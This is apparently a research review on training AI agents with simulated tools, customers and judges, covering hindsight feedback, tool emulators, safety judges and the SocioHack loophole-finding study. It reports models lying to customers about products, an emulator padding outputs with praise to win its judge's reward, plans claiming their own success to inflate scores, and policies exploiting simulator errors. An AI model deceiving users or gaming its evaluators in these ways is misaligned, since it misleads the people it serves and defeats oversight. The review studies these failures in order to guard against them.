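In the human study, 200 participants used versions of Llama-3-8B trained with DPO on either immediate feedback or partial hindsight. Ten people used each chatbot in each of ten scenarios. Participants chose questions from a short menu, read the chatbot's prepared answers and decided whether to buy. They rated the service from 1 to 5, learned whether their purchase met the requirement and rated it again. Buyers could then return the product, and Liang and colleagues counted a return as regret.

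| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People's first ratings of the chatbots were almost the same, so they could not tell at that point which one was misleading them. The rate of false claims across the ten scenarios fell from 80% to 0%. The reported p-value for the difference in utility is 4 × 10⁻⁸, which matches a test that treats the 100 people per chatbot as independent. But they all read answers from the same ten scenarios, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value implies.

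A separate check tested whether the simulated customer was a good substitute for people. In ten training scenarios with 30 participants each, the simulated customer always preferred the store that most participants chose, and its purchasing decisions matched people's 95% of the time.

The honesty also carried over to other tasks. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models choose true answers over common falsehoods, models scored higher than the originals after hindsight training and lower after immediate feedback. On HaluEval, which asks models to spot invented content, Llama-3-8B's accuracy on question answering was 57% before training, 50% after immediate feedback and 58% after hindsight. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) further tested the chatbots trained on immediate feedback and found that this training systematically increases indifference to truth. This finding supports the diagnosis, but it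 comes from the same trained models rather than new ones.

In a version published in July 2026, Liang and colleagues extend the work to restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses, and again find that hindsight feedback is better than immediate feedback.

### What the theory guarantees

The main theoretical argument compares two ways of valuing a conversation. Let $z$ be the person's state of mind after it, $s$ the facts of the world, and $U(s,z)$ the utility the person can expect when acting on $z$ while the facts are $s$. Then

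$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\left[U(s,z)\right], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^W}\left[U(s,z)\right]$$

Here $b$ is the person's belief about the facts, and $P^W$ is the world model's estimate of them. The conversation affects what the person does in both cases. In the first, it also changes the facts used to value that action, because the chatbot can persuade the person that a 4K television is an 8K one. In the second, those facts stay the same as long as $P^W$ does not depend on the conversation. Liang and colleagues suggest ensuring this by leaving the conversation out of the world model's prompt.

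They conclude that hindsight feedback is still beneficial when the outcomes come from the AI's own world model. The argument requires independence, but not an accurate world model. This feedback removes one incentive to mislead, but it doesn't guarantee good advice.

A separate lemma concerns how long the simulation must run. If it covers $N$ steps, rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, then the estimated difference in utility between two policies is within

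$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

of the true difference. For example, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between −1 and 1, true utilities can differ by at most 20. The possible error is about 6.3 after 10 simulated steps and 0.09 after 50. A theorem extends this to evaluators who compare two outcomes and choose the better one more often the larger the difference in reward.

Both results assume that the simulated events follow the true dynamics and that the evaluator correctly values what has happened so far. They limit only the error from stopping the simulation too early, and don't cover errors in the simulated events themselves. Stopping early was not a problem in the store, because the customer learns right after the purchase whether the television has 8K. It could be a problem when an agent deletes something and the deletion does damage weeks later.

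### Facts the chatbot could not change

In the store experiment, before the conversation began, a program picked a type of product and a price range, then marked each of eight features as present, absent or unspecified. The chatbot could lie about these features but couldn't change them.

In the January 2025 version of the preprint, Liang and colleagues write that the system next supplies "ground truth information about the outcome". In the June revision, they write that a world model simulates the outcome. The satisfaction and utility figures for partial hindsight are identical in both, so the two versions probably describe the same experiments. If so, the simulation mainly covered the customer's behaviour, and the facts about the products were correct.

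The human study has a similar limit. It shows that training with simulated customers can help real customers, but the products and their features were invented, so it doesn't test whether simulated facts can replace real ones.

The chatbot could still influence which fact the customer learned by changing which product the customer bought. In one case, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Option A had them for $950 and Option B had them for $770, but the chatbot trained on partial hindsight mentioned only Option A and said it was the only one that met the requirement. The customer bought it, for a true utility of 770/950, or about 0.81. With partial hindsight, the customer would have learned that the racks were adjustable, but not that Option B was $180 cheaper.

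On average, such omissions seem to have done little harm, because oracle hindsight raised utility by only 0.05 or 0.06. Liang and colleagues infer that the main problem was people's poor predictions of the outcome, not their limited information. Under partial hindsight, at least as the human study applied it, a customer who buys nothing learns nothing, so the feedback would also fail to correct a chatbot that wrongly talked customers out of a good purchase.

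### If the simulated facts are wrong

Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the world model do little harm because they don't depend on the chatbot's output, which leaves the chatbot no incentive to manipulate them. But a policy can benefit from an error without manipulating it.

Suppose the simulator wrongly gives 8K resolution to every television over $1,800. A customer who needs 8K and doesn't care about price visits a store that has no 8K television but sells a 4K one for $1,850. If the chatbot is honest, the customer buys nothing, and both the true and the simulated utility are 0. If the chatbot claims that the $1,850 television has 8K, the customer buys it. The simulated utility is then 1 and the true utility is −1, so training rewards the lie even though the conversation was not an input to the simulator.

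Random errors in the simulator are less dangerous, just as they are in a safety judge. If the simulator gives the wrong outcome for 20% of purchases, regardless of the product, a suitable purchase has an expected simulated utility of 0.6 and an unsuitable one −0.6, so selling the wrong product is still worse than selling nothing.

In its closest test of simulator exploitation, *RLHS* replaced the large world model with the chatbot's own smaller model, which simulated outcomes less accurately. With PPO, true utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12 while satisfaction rose from 0.41 to 0.49, widening the gap between them from 0.23 to 0.37. A wider gap is what we would expect if the policy exploited the simulator, but it was still far below the 1.68 under immediate feedback, so a moderately worse simulator evidently didn't eliminate the benefit of simulated hindsight. However, the test did not introduce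 a consistent error that favoured bad purchases, and no later experiment appears to have trained a policy on deliberately false hindsight.

Even a world model that starts out accurate can acquire large errors through training. In *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026), a language model predicted what would happen when a robot pushed an object. Its estimates of the danger were initially off by only 2.4 percentage points. The researchers then trained it on comparisons from a truthful judge, using the Bradley-Terry formula. Bhamidipaty and colleagues used the same kind of preference formula to repair their maze models.

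This training moved 33 to 43 percentage points of the model's probability onto outcomes that never occur under the given conditions. Training on observed outcomes, or with a formula that accounted for how the judge made its comparisons, kept the shift to 1.4 points or less. The distorted model overstated the danger and held back safe pushes. A hindsight trainer should therefore recheck the simulator's predictions against real outcomes after every update, even if the feedback was honest.

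### Outcomes written from the agent's own words

A tool emulator usually has no fixed list of facts like the store's product features, and works instead from a history that the agent partly wrote. Before deleting a storage volume, an agent might say that it is removing an old test copy. An emulator with no record of what the volume holds could treat that description as fact and report that only test data is gone.

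The store also left the chatbot little room to influence the outcome, because the conversation could affect it only through a choice among four options, which carries at most two bits of information. A tool-using agent, however, can vary every word of a command, script or comment that the emulator reads. Hiding the agent's commentary from the emulator would remove some of this influence, but the emulator still has to read the command.

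The simulated customers in *RLHS* remembered the conversation when they judged the service, so flattery could still have swayed them after they learned the outcome. An agent's explanation could likewise sway a safety judge that reads it, even if the judge also sees a correct outcome.

Developers can give agents fixed facts by storing the environment in a real database. *LOGIGEN* (2026) does this for customer-service tasks such as bookings and insurance claims. Language models write the business rules and convert them into database code, but the database then executes every tool call. An agent earns reward as the database approaches a target state. If the task is to add four records, each correct one earns about 0.25. If the agent attempts a change that breaks a coded rule, the database blocks the change and the agent receives a penalty. The agent cannot avoid this penalty through persuasive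 wording, but the penalty covers only the rules that the language models encoded.

The customers in *LOGIGEN* are still simulated, so an agent could adapt to one simulator's behavior even though the database determines its reward. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that simulated users can agree with a model's mistakes, so that the policy learns to win their approval instead of completing the task. However, Li and colleagues describe UserRL, which successfully used simulated users to train a mid-sized open model on tasks including travel planning and tool use. The model outperformed proprietary ones, and tests with real people confirmed the gains.

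## Safety and task training with tools simulated by a language model

UserRL's gains held up when real people replaced its simulated users. An agent trained with simulated tools can be tested in a similar way by giving it the real ones. Two projects have done this for ordinary tasks, and in both the training transferred. These results count against the expectation that simulated training fails outside the simulator, but the projects measured whether the agent finished its task, not whether it did any harm.

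### One model as both tool and judge

In Simia-RL, a method from *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, OpenAI's o4-mini writes the result of each tool call the agent makes. When the task ends, or after 40 turns at most, the same language model reads the whole run and gives a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure. The agent attempts each task 16 times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

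When the emulator lacks information, it makes some up. In one example, an agent looked up an airline customer whose full profile was missing from the prompt. The emulator reasoned that it could fill the gaps with plausible data, and it returned an email address, a date of birth and a membership level. Any consistent profile is enough for an agent to learn to change a booking, but invented details can determine whether an action is safe. For example, whether deleting a storage volume does harm depends on what the volume holds.

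The main test used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that had already learned to imitate simulated runs. The researchers trained it further on OfficeBench tasks that need one office application, then tested it on tasks that need two or three.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Two applications | Three applications |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 57.8% | 27.3% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with OfficeBench's own tools | 60.8% | 28.6% |
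| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with simulated tools | 64.7% | 34.5% |

The percentages are consistent with test sets of about 51 and 55 tasks, so simulated training came out ahead by roughly five tasks. That difference could be chance, so it is safer to conclude only that simulated training did not do visibly worse. On τ²-Bench, which covers airline and retail customer service, simulated training raised the average score from 40.1% to 42.8% for the same model and from 49.3% to 51.0% for Qwen3-8B. There was no comparison with real tools on that benchmark.

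The researchers suggest that the emulator helped because it gave better feedback than the real software. OfficeBench returns the same short message for every failure of a given kind, whereas o4-mini returned a message saying that a proposed meeting overlapped with a lunch break, and the agent corrected the time. Such feedback helps the agent learn, but it also makes the simulator less realistic. An emulator that warned the agent before each destructive call could teach it to rely on warnings that many real tools don't give.

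Using one model as both emulator and judge also allows errors to go unnoticed. If o4-mini wrongly reports that a file was saved, it will probably count the file as saved when it grades the run. In terms of the cost gap, the judge would not correct the emulator's error. OfficeBench can expose such mistakes afterwards because it checks the finished work, but that check would miss most side effects.

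### An emulator trained for the job

The Qwen team, which develops Alibaba's language models, trained its own emulator instead of prompting a general-purpose model. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes two versions, the larger with 397 billion parameters. Both simulate seven kinds of environment: tool servers, web search, command lines, code repositories, Android phones, websites and desktop computers. All inputs and outputs are text.

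The emulator first learned to predict environment responses from recorded interactions, alongside reference material on subjects such as law and medicine. The whole project drew on more than ten million recorded runs. Next, the emulator learned to imitate about 7,000 examples of step-by-step reasoning followed by a prediction. Finally, reinforcement learning rewarded accurate predictions. A language-model judge supplied 90% of this reward and coded checks supplied the rest.

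During reinforcement learning, the emulator began adding praise to its own predictions. Phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" raised the judge's scores without making the predictions more accurate. The team countered this by using the coded checks, requiring exact matches wherever the history determines the right answer, and passing only the prediction itself to the judge. The reward hacking happened in the emulator, not the agent, but it still matters for safety judges because an emulator that tends to report success would give them reassuring text about whatever the agent had just done.

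To measure fidelity, the team recorded five strong models working on nine established benchmarks and built AgentWorldBench from 2,170 of the recorded steps. A judge compares each predicted response with the real one on format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and quality. The larger emulator averaged 58.7 out of 100, just ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.3. Web search was the hardest domain, with a best score of 37.8, and factual accuracy was the weakest of the five dimensions.

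One scoring rule limits what a safety researcher can learn from this benchmark. Predictions must match exactly when the history determines the answer, but the contents of files that existed before the run need only look plausible. This is fair because the emulator has no way to determine what those files contained. However, an emulator could generate old test files where a company keeps its customer records and lose few points.

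### Controlled simulation and a live search engine

Training the agent with an emulator that simulated the tools without further guidance achieved little. On Tool Decathlon, a benchmark covering 32 applications, the agent's success rate went from 32.4% to 31.5%. On MCPMark, a set of 127 multi-step tasks, it went from 21.5% to 24.6%. The team then told the emulator about hidden parts of the environment, such as database contents and permissions, and instructed it to return errors or incomplete results at chosen points. With this controlled simulation, success rose to 36.1% on Tool Decathlon and 33.8% on MCPMark. Both benchmarks test the agent in real environments.

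The instructions both gave the emulator more information and made the tasks harder, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. In safety training, a developer could use such instructions to tell the emulator that a volume holds the backups and have it show the damage when the agent deletes the volume. This would only fill gaps in the emulator's information that the developer already knew about.

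For web search, the team built 1,000 fictional worlds, each based on a database of 300 to 500 rows of invented facts. One contained a ranking of smartphone sales in 2029. An agent can't answer questions about such a world from memory, so it has to search. The team also had the emulator show only fragments of the answer in search results, so the agent had to open pages.

The researchers then tested the agent on WideSearch, where it has to fill in tables from the real web. Over 60 steps of training in simulation, its score for individual table entries, which combines accuracy and completeness, rose from 34.0 to 50.3. An agent trained for the same number of steps with a live search engine reached 45.6. However, the first agent trained on questions about fictional worlds, which a live search engine couldn't answer, so the two agents must have trained on different questions. This may account for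 part of the difference in scores. Searching also changes nothing in the world, so the test had little opportunity to reveal harm.

The agents also developed different habits. In simulation, agents opened full pages more often, with the average rising from 2.5 to 4.0 times per run. With the live search engine, the average fell from 2.5 to 1.5 because real search results often contained enough information. The simulation-trained agent had adapted to a peculiarity of its simulator, and the resulting habit happened to suit a test that rewards complete tables. Adapting to a different peculiarity could be dangerous. For example, if every simulated deletion could be undone, an agent might learn to delete first and check later.

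The Qwen team says testing in real environments removes the worry that the gains came from exploiting the simulator. This is right about the gains the team measured there, since any exploitation can't have cancelled them. But the agent may also have learned behaviors that worked only in simulation. Checking for these would require comparing simulated and real scores for the same saved versions of the policy.

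The quality of the emulator clearly affected the agent's scores. The team created 4,000 simulated environments in the style of OpenClaw, an open-source platform for personal agents, and trained the same model with two emulators. With Qwen3.6-Plus, which was not specially trained as an emulator, scores on two benchmarks went from 65.4 to 66.7 and from 47.9 to 47.8. With the purpose-built emulator, they reached 69.7 and 55.0. Training with the poorer emulator thus brought little improvement, though these tests can't show whether it also made the agent less safe.

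### A tracked state for the judge

The Qwen team concludes that simulated training depends on a detailed starting state. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) describes proxy state-based evaluation, a system built at PayPal that starts from such a state and updates it as the agent works. The system simulates shopping and account services.

Each of its 208 scenarios lists the customer's goal, facts such as the account balance, and the state the account should end in. One language model plays the customer and another writes the tool results. After every tool call, a third model rereads the history and writes the account's current state, which the second model reads before writing the next result. A judge then compares the final tracked state and the conversation with what the scenario requires. This judge resembles a simulation-informed safety judge because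 it reads a simulated state as well as the agent's words, but it assesses whether the agent met the customer's goal rather than whether it acted safely.

A separate judge found tool hallucinations in 1.33% of runs. The rate rose to 3.61% when a weaker model tracked the state, and also rose when the researchers removed facts from the scenarios. People checked 50 tracked states and judged 92% correct.

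The definition of a hallucination leaves out the errors that matter most for safety. A tool result counts as hallucinated if it contains information that neither the scenario nor the agent's request supports. Omitting a harmful side effect adds no such information, so it doesn't count. As the definition is written, repeating a false claim from the agent's request wouldn't count either.

The count is also uncertain. Chuang and colleagues compared the judge with two human experts on 50 conversations. At a rate of 1.33%, a sample of that size would contain fewer than one conversation with a hallucination on average, so the comparison provides little evidence of how many the judge misses. The three disagreed in about 5% of cases, which is about four times the hallucination rate the judge was measuring.

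### How selection can raise a small error rate

Even a perfect count on ordinary runs would not limit the error rate after training, because training changes how often each kind of run occurs. Let $p$ be the share of runs that contain an emulator error, and let $W$ be the largest factor by which training increases the probability of any run. If the emulator stays the same, then

$$p_{\text{after}} \le W\,p$$

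$W$ was small in Chuang and colleagues' training. In one version, they collected 1,570 of the agent's own runs, kept the 1,078 that the judge passed and trained the agent to imitate them. Keeping 69% of the runs can increase the share of any type of run by a factor of at most 1.46, so an error rate of 1.33% could rise to at most 1.9% among those kept.

Reinforcement learning can select much harder. Suppose a policy attempts a task 16 times, runs with an emulator error always score best, and the policy then learns to copy its best attempt. The chance that at least one of the 16 attempts contains an error is

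$$1-(1-0.0133)^{16} \approx 0.19$$

In the worst case, one round of selection would raise the error rate from 1.33% to 19%, and a second would raise it to 97%. Errors that make the task harder, such as false failure messages, would become rarer. But when training penalises harm, selection favours errors that hide harm, because they improve the score.

Chuang and colleagues also checked whether their gains depended on one emulator. Before training, the agent met the customer's goal in 65.6% of runs. Imitating its own successful runs raised this only to 67.1%, while imitating GPT-5's successful runs raised it to 77.3%. Imitating GPT-5 still helped when Gemini-2.5-Pro simulated all the roles and judged the runs, raising the rate from 64.6% to 80.0%. When GPT-5 simulated the roles and Gemini judged, the rate rose from 53.8% to 71.9%.

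These results make it unlikely that the agent had merely learned one emulator's errors. However, training by imitation does little to encourage an agent to find such errors. Each emulator was also a language model working from the same lists of facts, so a hazard left out of a scenario would be missing with every emulator.

### Drift away from familiar states

Errors can build up within a single run. Li and colleagues report that trained emulators predict about 99% of steps correctly in structured text environments, such as simulated households. At that rate, if errors were independent, about 61% of 50-step runs would contain no errors. An early error can also cause later ones, because the emulator reads its own previous output.

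Hallucination drift adds to this over the course of training, as the policy moves into states that the emulator's data rarely covered. Tool use is especially vulnerable to this drift. In one comparison that Li and colleagues review, emulators of closed environments stopped improving after about 20,000 recorded runs, while an emulator of software tools was still improving at 160,000. The recorded runs evidently missed much of the tools' behaviour.

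One remedy is to keep the state in a database, as *LOGIGEN* does. Another is to restrict what the emulator can write, for instance to code that a browser can display as a page, although the page may still have the wrong contents. A third is to update the emulator together with the policy. DynaWeb, a system for web agents, does this and mixes a small share of real expert runs into the simulated ones.

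Standard measures of accuracy can also give high scores to predictions that lack an important detail. Li and colleagues describe predicted shop pages that closely match the real page but lack the one product the agent needs. The BehR method addresses this by rewarding the emulator when the predicted page and the real page would lead a fixed agent to the same next action. For safety training, a developer could reward an emulator when a safety judge reaches the same verdict on the predicted outcome as on the real one. The reward would then depend more on whether the output mentions the backups than on its overall wording.

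Li and colleagues describe hallucination drift without measuring it, and its size for simulated tools remains unclear. The closest measurement comes from Lin and colleagues, whose predictor grew less accurate during training. By step 64, their policy strongly favoured a badly overrated proposal for one family of models. Simia-RL also trained for 64 steps, and its agents improved on real tasks, so training length alone does not explain drift. It may depend on whether the policy happens to find an error that increases its reward.

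### Safety rewards that ignore the outcome

Sha, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning*, trained two models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, to handle dangerous requests and dangerous tools. A DeepSeek model wrote 20,000 user requests and 5,000 tool texts in advance. A sandbox intercepted each tool call, ran a stored function and returned the result, so no language model generated the results during training. If the agent asked the user for approval, the sandbox answered yes or no at random.

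The reward depends on labels that the researchers attached before the run. The agent has to carry out a benign request without asking, refuse a malicious one without calling any tool, and ask for approval for a sensitive one and obey the answer. If a tool's output contains malicious instructions, the agent has to alert the user. Coded rules check this behaviour, and a small classifier decides whether a reply is a refusal. Sha and colleagues added the classifier because models rewarded only for omitting the tool-call marker still tried to call tools without the marker.

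No judge looks at what the tool did, so the agent can't reduce its penalty by making a harmful action produce a harmless-looking result. But this also means the reward misses any harm that only the result would reveal. An approved deletion receives the full reward regardless of what it destroys, and because approval is random, a disastrous deletion is as likely to be approved as a routine cleanup.

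The table compares the models before and after training on both kinds of threat. Higher is better except in the InjecAgent row, which measures how often instructions planted in tool results succeed.

| Test | 7B before | 7B after | 14B before | 14B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' own malicious requests | 0.9 | 99.9 | 5.6 | 99.2 |
| Researchers' own malicious tools | 0.0 | 92.5 | 0.0 | 94.6 |
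| Agent-SafetyBench | 15.3 | 50.1 | 31.9 | 43.5 |
| InjecAgent (lower is better) | 36.8 | 28.3 | 12.4 | 3.0 |
| Researchers' own ordinary tasks | 56.0 | 92.5 | 75.0 | 94.6 |
| BFCL, a test of correct tool calls | 95.3 | 91.3 | 95.5 | 67.3 |

Both models scored at least 86 on all of the researchers' own tests, but their results on outside tests were much more mixed. The larger model gained about 20 points on the researchers' ordinary tasks and lost 28 on BFCL. It had apparently learned the conventions of its training environment and lost some of its general tool-use ability. The simulated outcomes didn't affect the reward, so this isn't emulator exploitation, but it does show that scores in a training-like environment can rise while performance elsewhere falls.

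Sha and colleagues also trained versions on dangerous user requests alone, without dangerous tools. The results are weak evidence that this training shifts risk towards a hazard absent from training, in this case planted instructions. On InjecAgent, which tests for that hazard, the attack rate for the larger model rose from 12.4% to 51.4%, but on a harder version of the test it fell from 43.6% to 34.2%. The smaller model improved on both.

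### Safety judges that read simulated runs

RUBAS, by Loye and colleagues, also prepares its tools in advance. A language model wrote Python code for 805 tools in 82 environments, and GPT-5.1 produced 2,353 tasks, of which 2,000 are harmful. For each task, GPT-5.1 also wrote a checklist that specifies, for example, which tools the agent must avoid and what it may pass to the others. Qwen3Guard, a small safety model, decides whether the final reply is a refusal, and programs check every other item. Runs last at most four turns, which leaves little time for delayed harm to appear.

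For comparison, Loye and colleagues trained the same models with two simpler rewards. The first was an adapted version of Sha and colleagues' rules. The second was 1 if Qwen3Guard rated the run safe and −1 if it rated the run unsafe. Loye and colleagues define a run as including the tool results, so training with the second reward comes close to training against a simulation-informed judge. Each cell below gives the average risk score on four safety benchmarks, where lower is better, followed by the BFCL score.

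| Reward | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 52.7 / 83.7 | 54.8 / 85.3 | 37.1 / 68.4 |
| Simple rules | 24.2 / 80.8 | 26.4 / 81.2 | 24.6 / 0.0 |
| Safety judge | 26.0 / 79.2 | 27.7 / 82.3 | 20.7 / 0.0 |
| Checklist (RUBAS) | 15.9 / 79.5 | 24.8 / 82.5 | 28.2 / 71.0 |

Training with the judge roughly halved the measured risk of both Qwen models and slightly reduced their usefulness. If those models had mainly learned to fool the judge, their risk on other benchmarks should not have fallen so far. The GLM model broke down under both simpler rewards, repeating text or failing to call tools in each of three training attempts. Its risk score was still better under the judge than under the checklist, so a developer who looked only at safety would have preferred the broken model.

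The effect also varied widely between hazards, which the averages don't show. With the checklist, Qwen3-8B's score for carrying out openly malicious requests fell from 52.9 to 0. On Agent Security Bench, the success rate of attacks through the user's prompt fell only from 91.3% to 47.3%, and for GLM it hardly changed, going from 69.5% to 69.8%. When people revised the checklists for a sample of 200 tasks, they mostly made them stricter, so the model-written versions tended to be too lenient, which is more dangerous in a training signal than being too strict.

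In MOSAIC, Agarwal and colleagues' method, the judge that compares pairs of runs also reads what the tools returned. The agents train in Agent-SafetyBench's environments, and their reward also includes up to two points for correct formatting and a deduction for length. The researchers then tested the agents on benchmarks with different tools and tasks.

The judge had been asked for the safer and more appropriate run, but the effect of training depended on how cautious the model was at the start. Qwen2.5-7B's score for harmful behaviour fell from 0.18 to 0.09, and the share of malicious tasks it refused rose from 74% to 87%. Phi-4 had been overcautious, refusing 43% of harmless tasks. Training reduced this to 19%, but its harm score rose from 0.06 to 0.09, and the success rate of planted instructions rose from 28% to 39%.

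Together, the judge comparison by Loye and colleagues and the work of Agarwal and colleagues cover much of the process in question. In both, a policy trains on a language model's safety verdicts about runs with simulated tools, and most of the models that still worked afterward were safer on other benchmarks. A policy that had learned only its own simulator's errors would not improve like this. But the other benchmarks mostly use simulated tools too. If all of these simulators represent a deletion as a single line of output, an agent could pass every test without learning to check what else the deletion destroys.

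No published experiment has given such an agent live tools and counted the harm, though Loye and colleagues call for validation with live tools. Researchers could follow the design of the Qwen team's search experiment, which trained one agent in simulation and another with the real tool, then tested both on the real tool. A safety experiment would have to run the real tool on a disposable copy of a company's systems and measure both simulated and real harm at several points during training. To distinguish a harm rate of 2% from one of 4% by the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 1,100 runs in each condition.

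## SocioHack: a test of whether the policy learned the rules or the simulator

Researchers can't safely compare some simulated environments with real ones. For example, they couldn't let a language model try hundreds of schemes on a real tax office. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated institutions, and trained a language model to earn points in them. The model found many loopholes that real regulators later closed. But the simulator that awarded the points was also a language model, so the trained model might have found errors in the simulator instead of gaps in the rules.

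### From a written plan to a score

The policy, Qwen3-30B-A3B, reads a description of an institution, its role there, the rules it must obey and a scoring rubric. In a social media environment, for example, the rubric gives one point per 1,000 views and deducts 10 points if the platform removes the content and 100 if it suspends the account. The policy then writes a plan in prose. It uses no tools and cannot react to what happens.

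A second language model, Gemini 3 Flash, scores the plan and stays fixed during training. It uses two documents that the policy can't see. One lists the possible actions, and the other describes the dynamics (the starting values of the state variables and how each action changes them). Gemini identifies which listed actions the plan would trigger, estimates the resulting state and adds up the points under the rubric. One model acts as both emulator and judge, as in Simia-RL. The score mostly measures what the actor gains, so it is less like a safety cost than the verdicts in the work of Loye and colleagues are.

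Liu and colleagues wrote the dynamics down in advance because people and language models give inconsistent answers when asked directly about a plan's social consequences. But a language model still has to interpret the dynamics, under instructions to "estimate" the outcome.

Training lasts ten rounds, with six plans per round. Each plan first receives an eligibility score:

$$\eta = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the plan is malformed or breaks a current rule} \\ 0.5 & \text{if it is valid but does not beat the best score so far} \\ 1 & \text{if it is valid and beats the best score so far} \end{cases}$$

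Each valid plan also receives a value $q$ between 0 and 1 based on its rank in the group. A valid plan earns $R = \eta + q$, and an invalid one earns 0. Training subtracts the group's average reward from each plan's $R$, then makes the plan more likely if the result is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose the best score so far is 300, two of the six plans break a rule, and the others score 280, 290, 310 and 500. If the ranks are spaced evenly from 0 to 1, the four valid plans earn 0.5, 0.83, 1.67 and 2. The group average is 0.83, so training reinforces the plans that scored 310 and 500. The top plan would have earned the same reward with a score of 311, so a wildly inflated score brings no extra reward. But a plan still earns the full reward if a simulator error lifts it to the top. If the 500 came from such an error, it would also become the new record, and a later plan correctly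 scored at 400 would get only half a point for eligibility.

After each round, Gemini writes a new rule, called a patch, against each loophole that a plan exploited. The patches appear in the policy's next prompt, and a plan that breaks one gets no reward.

### What the training found

The Historical set contains 32 environments based on real regulations, with their later amendments removed and used as the answer key. In the 20 Synthetic environments, GPT-5.1 planted loopholes of known types and people checked the results. The 20 Fictional environments move the same loopholes to invented worlds.

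Gemini also compares the plans with the amendments and marks a match when a plan exploits the weakness that an amendment closed. Recall is the share of amendments that at least one plan matches, and precision is the share of distinct plans that match an amendment.

Liu and colleagues compared training with three kinds of search that also used 60 plans per environment but did not change the model's weights. Best-of-N sampling generates all the plans without any patches. Repeated prompting adds the patches round by round, as training does. Evolutionary search uses a language model to combine and vary high-scoring plans.

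| Method | Historical: recall | Historical: precision | Synthetic: recall | Fictional: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N sampling | 53.75% | 84.34% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Repeated prompting | 42.81% | 79.32% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Evolutionary search | 53.44% | 78.73% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 90.85% | 51.95% | 52.10% |

The Historical percentages are consistent with ten amendments per environment, or 320 in all. On that count, training found 196, best-of-N sampling 172 and repeated prompting 137. Repeated prompting gives the model the same kind of patches as training does, so the 59-amendment gap between them is good evidence that changing the weights helped the search. On the other two sets, at least one method without training did better than training. Four other open models matched 46% to 52% of the Historical amendments after the same training, less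 than the main model matched with best-of-N sampling alone.

Larger penalties did little to stop the policy from finding loopholes. Liu and colleagues multiplied the rubric's deductions by factors from 0 to 20 and retrained the policy each time. With larger penalties, the first loophole took longer to appear, but recall stayed roughly flat. The loopholes may actually avoid the penalized outcomes, or the simulator may fail to show those outcomes, in which case the penalty is zero whatever the multiplier. Recall counts a loophole even if it appears only once, so these results don't show whether the policy used loopholes less often when the penalties were larger.

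### Exploiting the rules and exploiting the simulator

A hospital, for example, might earn a point for every patient it discharges and lose one for every readmission within a month. According to the written dynamics, patients sent home too early often return after five weeks. A plan to discharge everyone early exploits the rules, because anyone who applied the rules and dynamics correctly would give it a high score.

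Now suppose those patients do return within a week under the dynamics. A plan includes a reassuring phone call after each early discharge, and the simulator wrongly predicts that nobody will return. This plan exploits the simulator because its high score depends on the simulator's mistake, which rewriting the hospital's rules would not correct.

Let $v(y)$ be the score that a plan $y$ would get if someone applied the written dynamics and rubric correctly, and let $e(y)$ be the simulator's error. The simulated score is then $\hat{v}(y) = v(y) + e(y)$, and its average rise over training has two parts:

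$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[\hat{v}] = \Delta\,\mathbb{E}[v] + \Delta\,\mathbb{E}[e]$$

Exploiting the rules raises the first part and exploiting the simulator raises the second, but the training curve shows only their sum. Even $v$ may not match the real world, because real patients might not return when the dynamics predict they will.

Some of SocioHack's highest scores could have come from exploiting either the rules or the simulator. In a social media environment, the trained policy's best score was about 18,000 points, compared with 720 for repeated prompting. At one point per 1,000 views, that would mean about 18 million views. The simulator had to infer that audience from a written plan, so the policy may have found a gap in the platform's rules, or the simulator may have treated the plan's promises as results.

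A plan that describes its own success could also introduce errors. One published plan for buying airline tickets combines several tricks for paying less than the fare rules intend, but it also states that the traveler "achieves a high-reward score" and arrives safely. Similar statements misled a judge in early experiments for *AdvancedIF* (2025), which trained models to follow complex instructions. The policy learned to add sentences such as "all instructions are followed", and the judge gave it undeserved rewards. The researchers fixed this by having the judge check explicitly for such text. A test for SocioHack would be to delete every sentence that predicts success and score the plans again. The method of buying tickets would be unchanged, so any drop in score would come from the simulator.

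### Checking how the simulator reads plans

Liu and colleagues had human reviewers check the simulator's first step, picking out the actions that a plan would trigger. The reviewers agreed with the simulator 89.8% of the time, but they did not check the estimated states or the scores. In the hospital example, the simulator would pass this check by correctly identifying the early discharges, then make its mistake at the next step.

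An average agreement rate is also a poor guide to the plans that training rewards most, because selection favours misreadings that raise the score. Checking only the top-ranked plans would therefore be more informative than checking a random sample.

### Asking the policy to predict the score

In another test, Liu and colleagues checked whether the policy model itself had learned how the simulator behaves. They showed it 441 matched pairs of plans and asked which plan in each pair would score higher. It was right 53.7% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The reasoning is that a policy that had learned the simulator's tendencies should have done better.

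The order of the plans had a much larger effect than their quality. Accuracy was 66.0% in one order and 41.5% in the other, which is consistent with a test that showed every pair in both orders. If the orders differed in whether the better plan came first, the model chose one position 66.0% of the time when the better plan was there and 58.5% of the time when the worse plan was there. A preference this strong could hide a modest ability to predict the scores. With 441 pairs, the margin of error is also as much as 4.7 points, so the result is compatible with both guessing and an accuracy of 58%.

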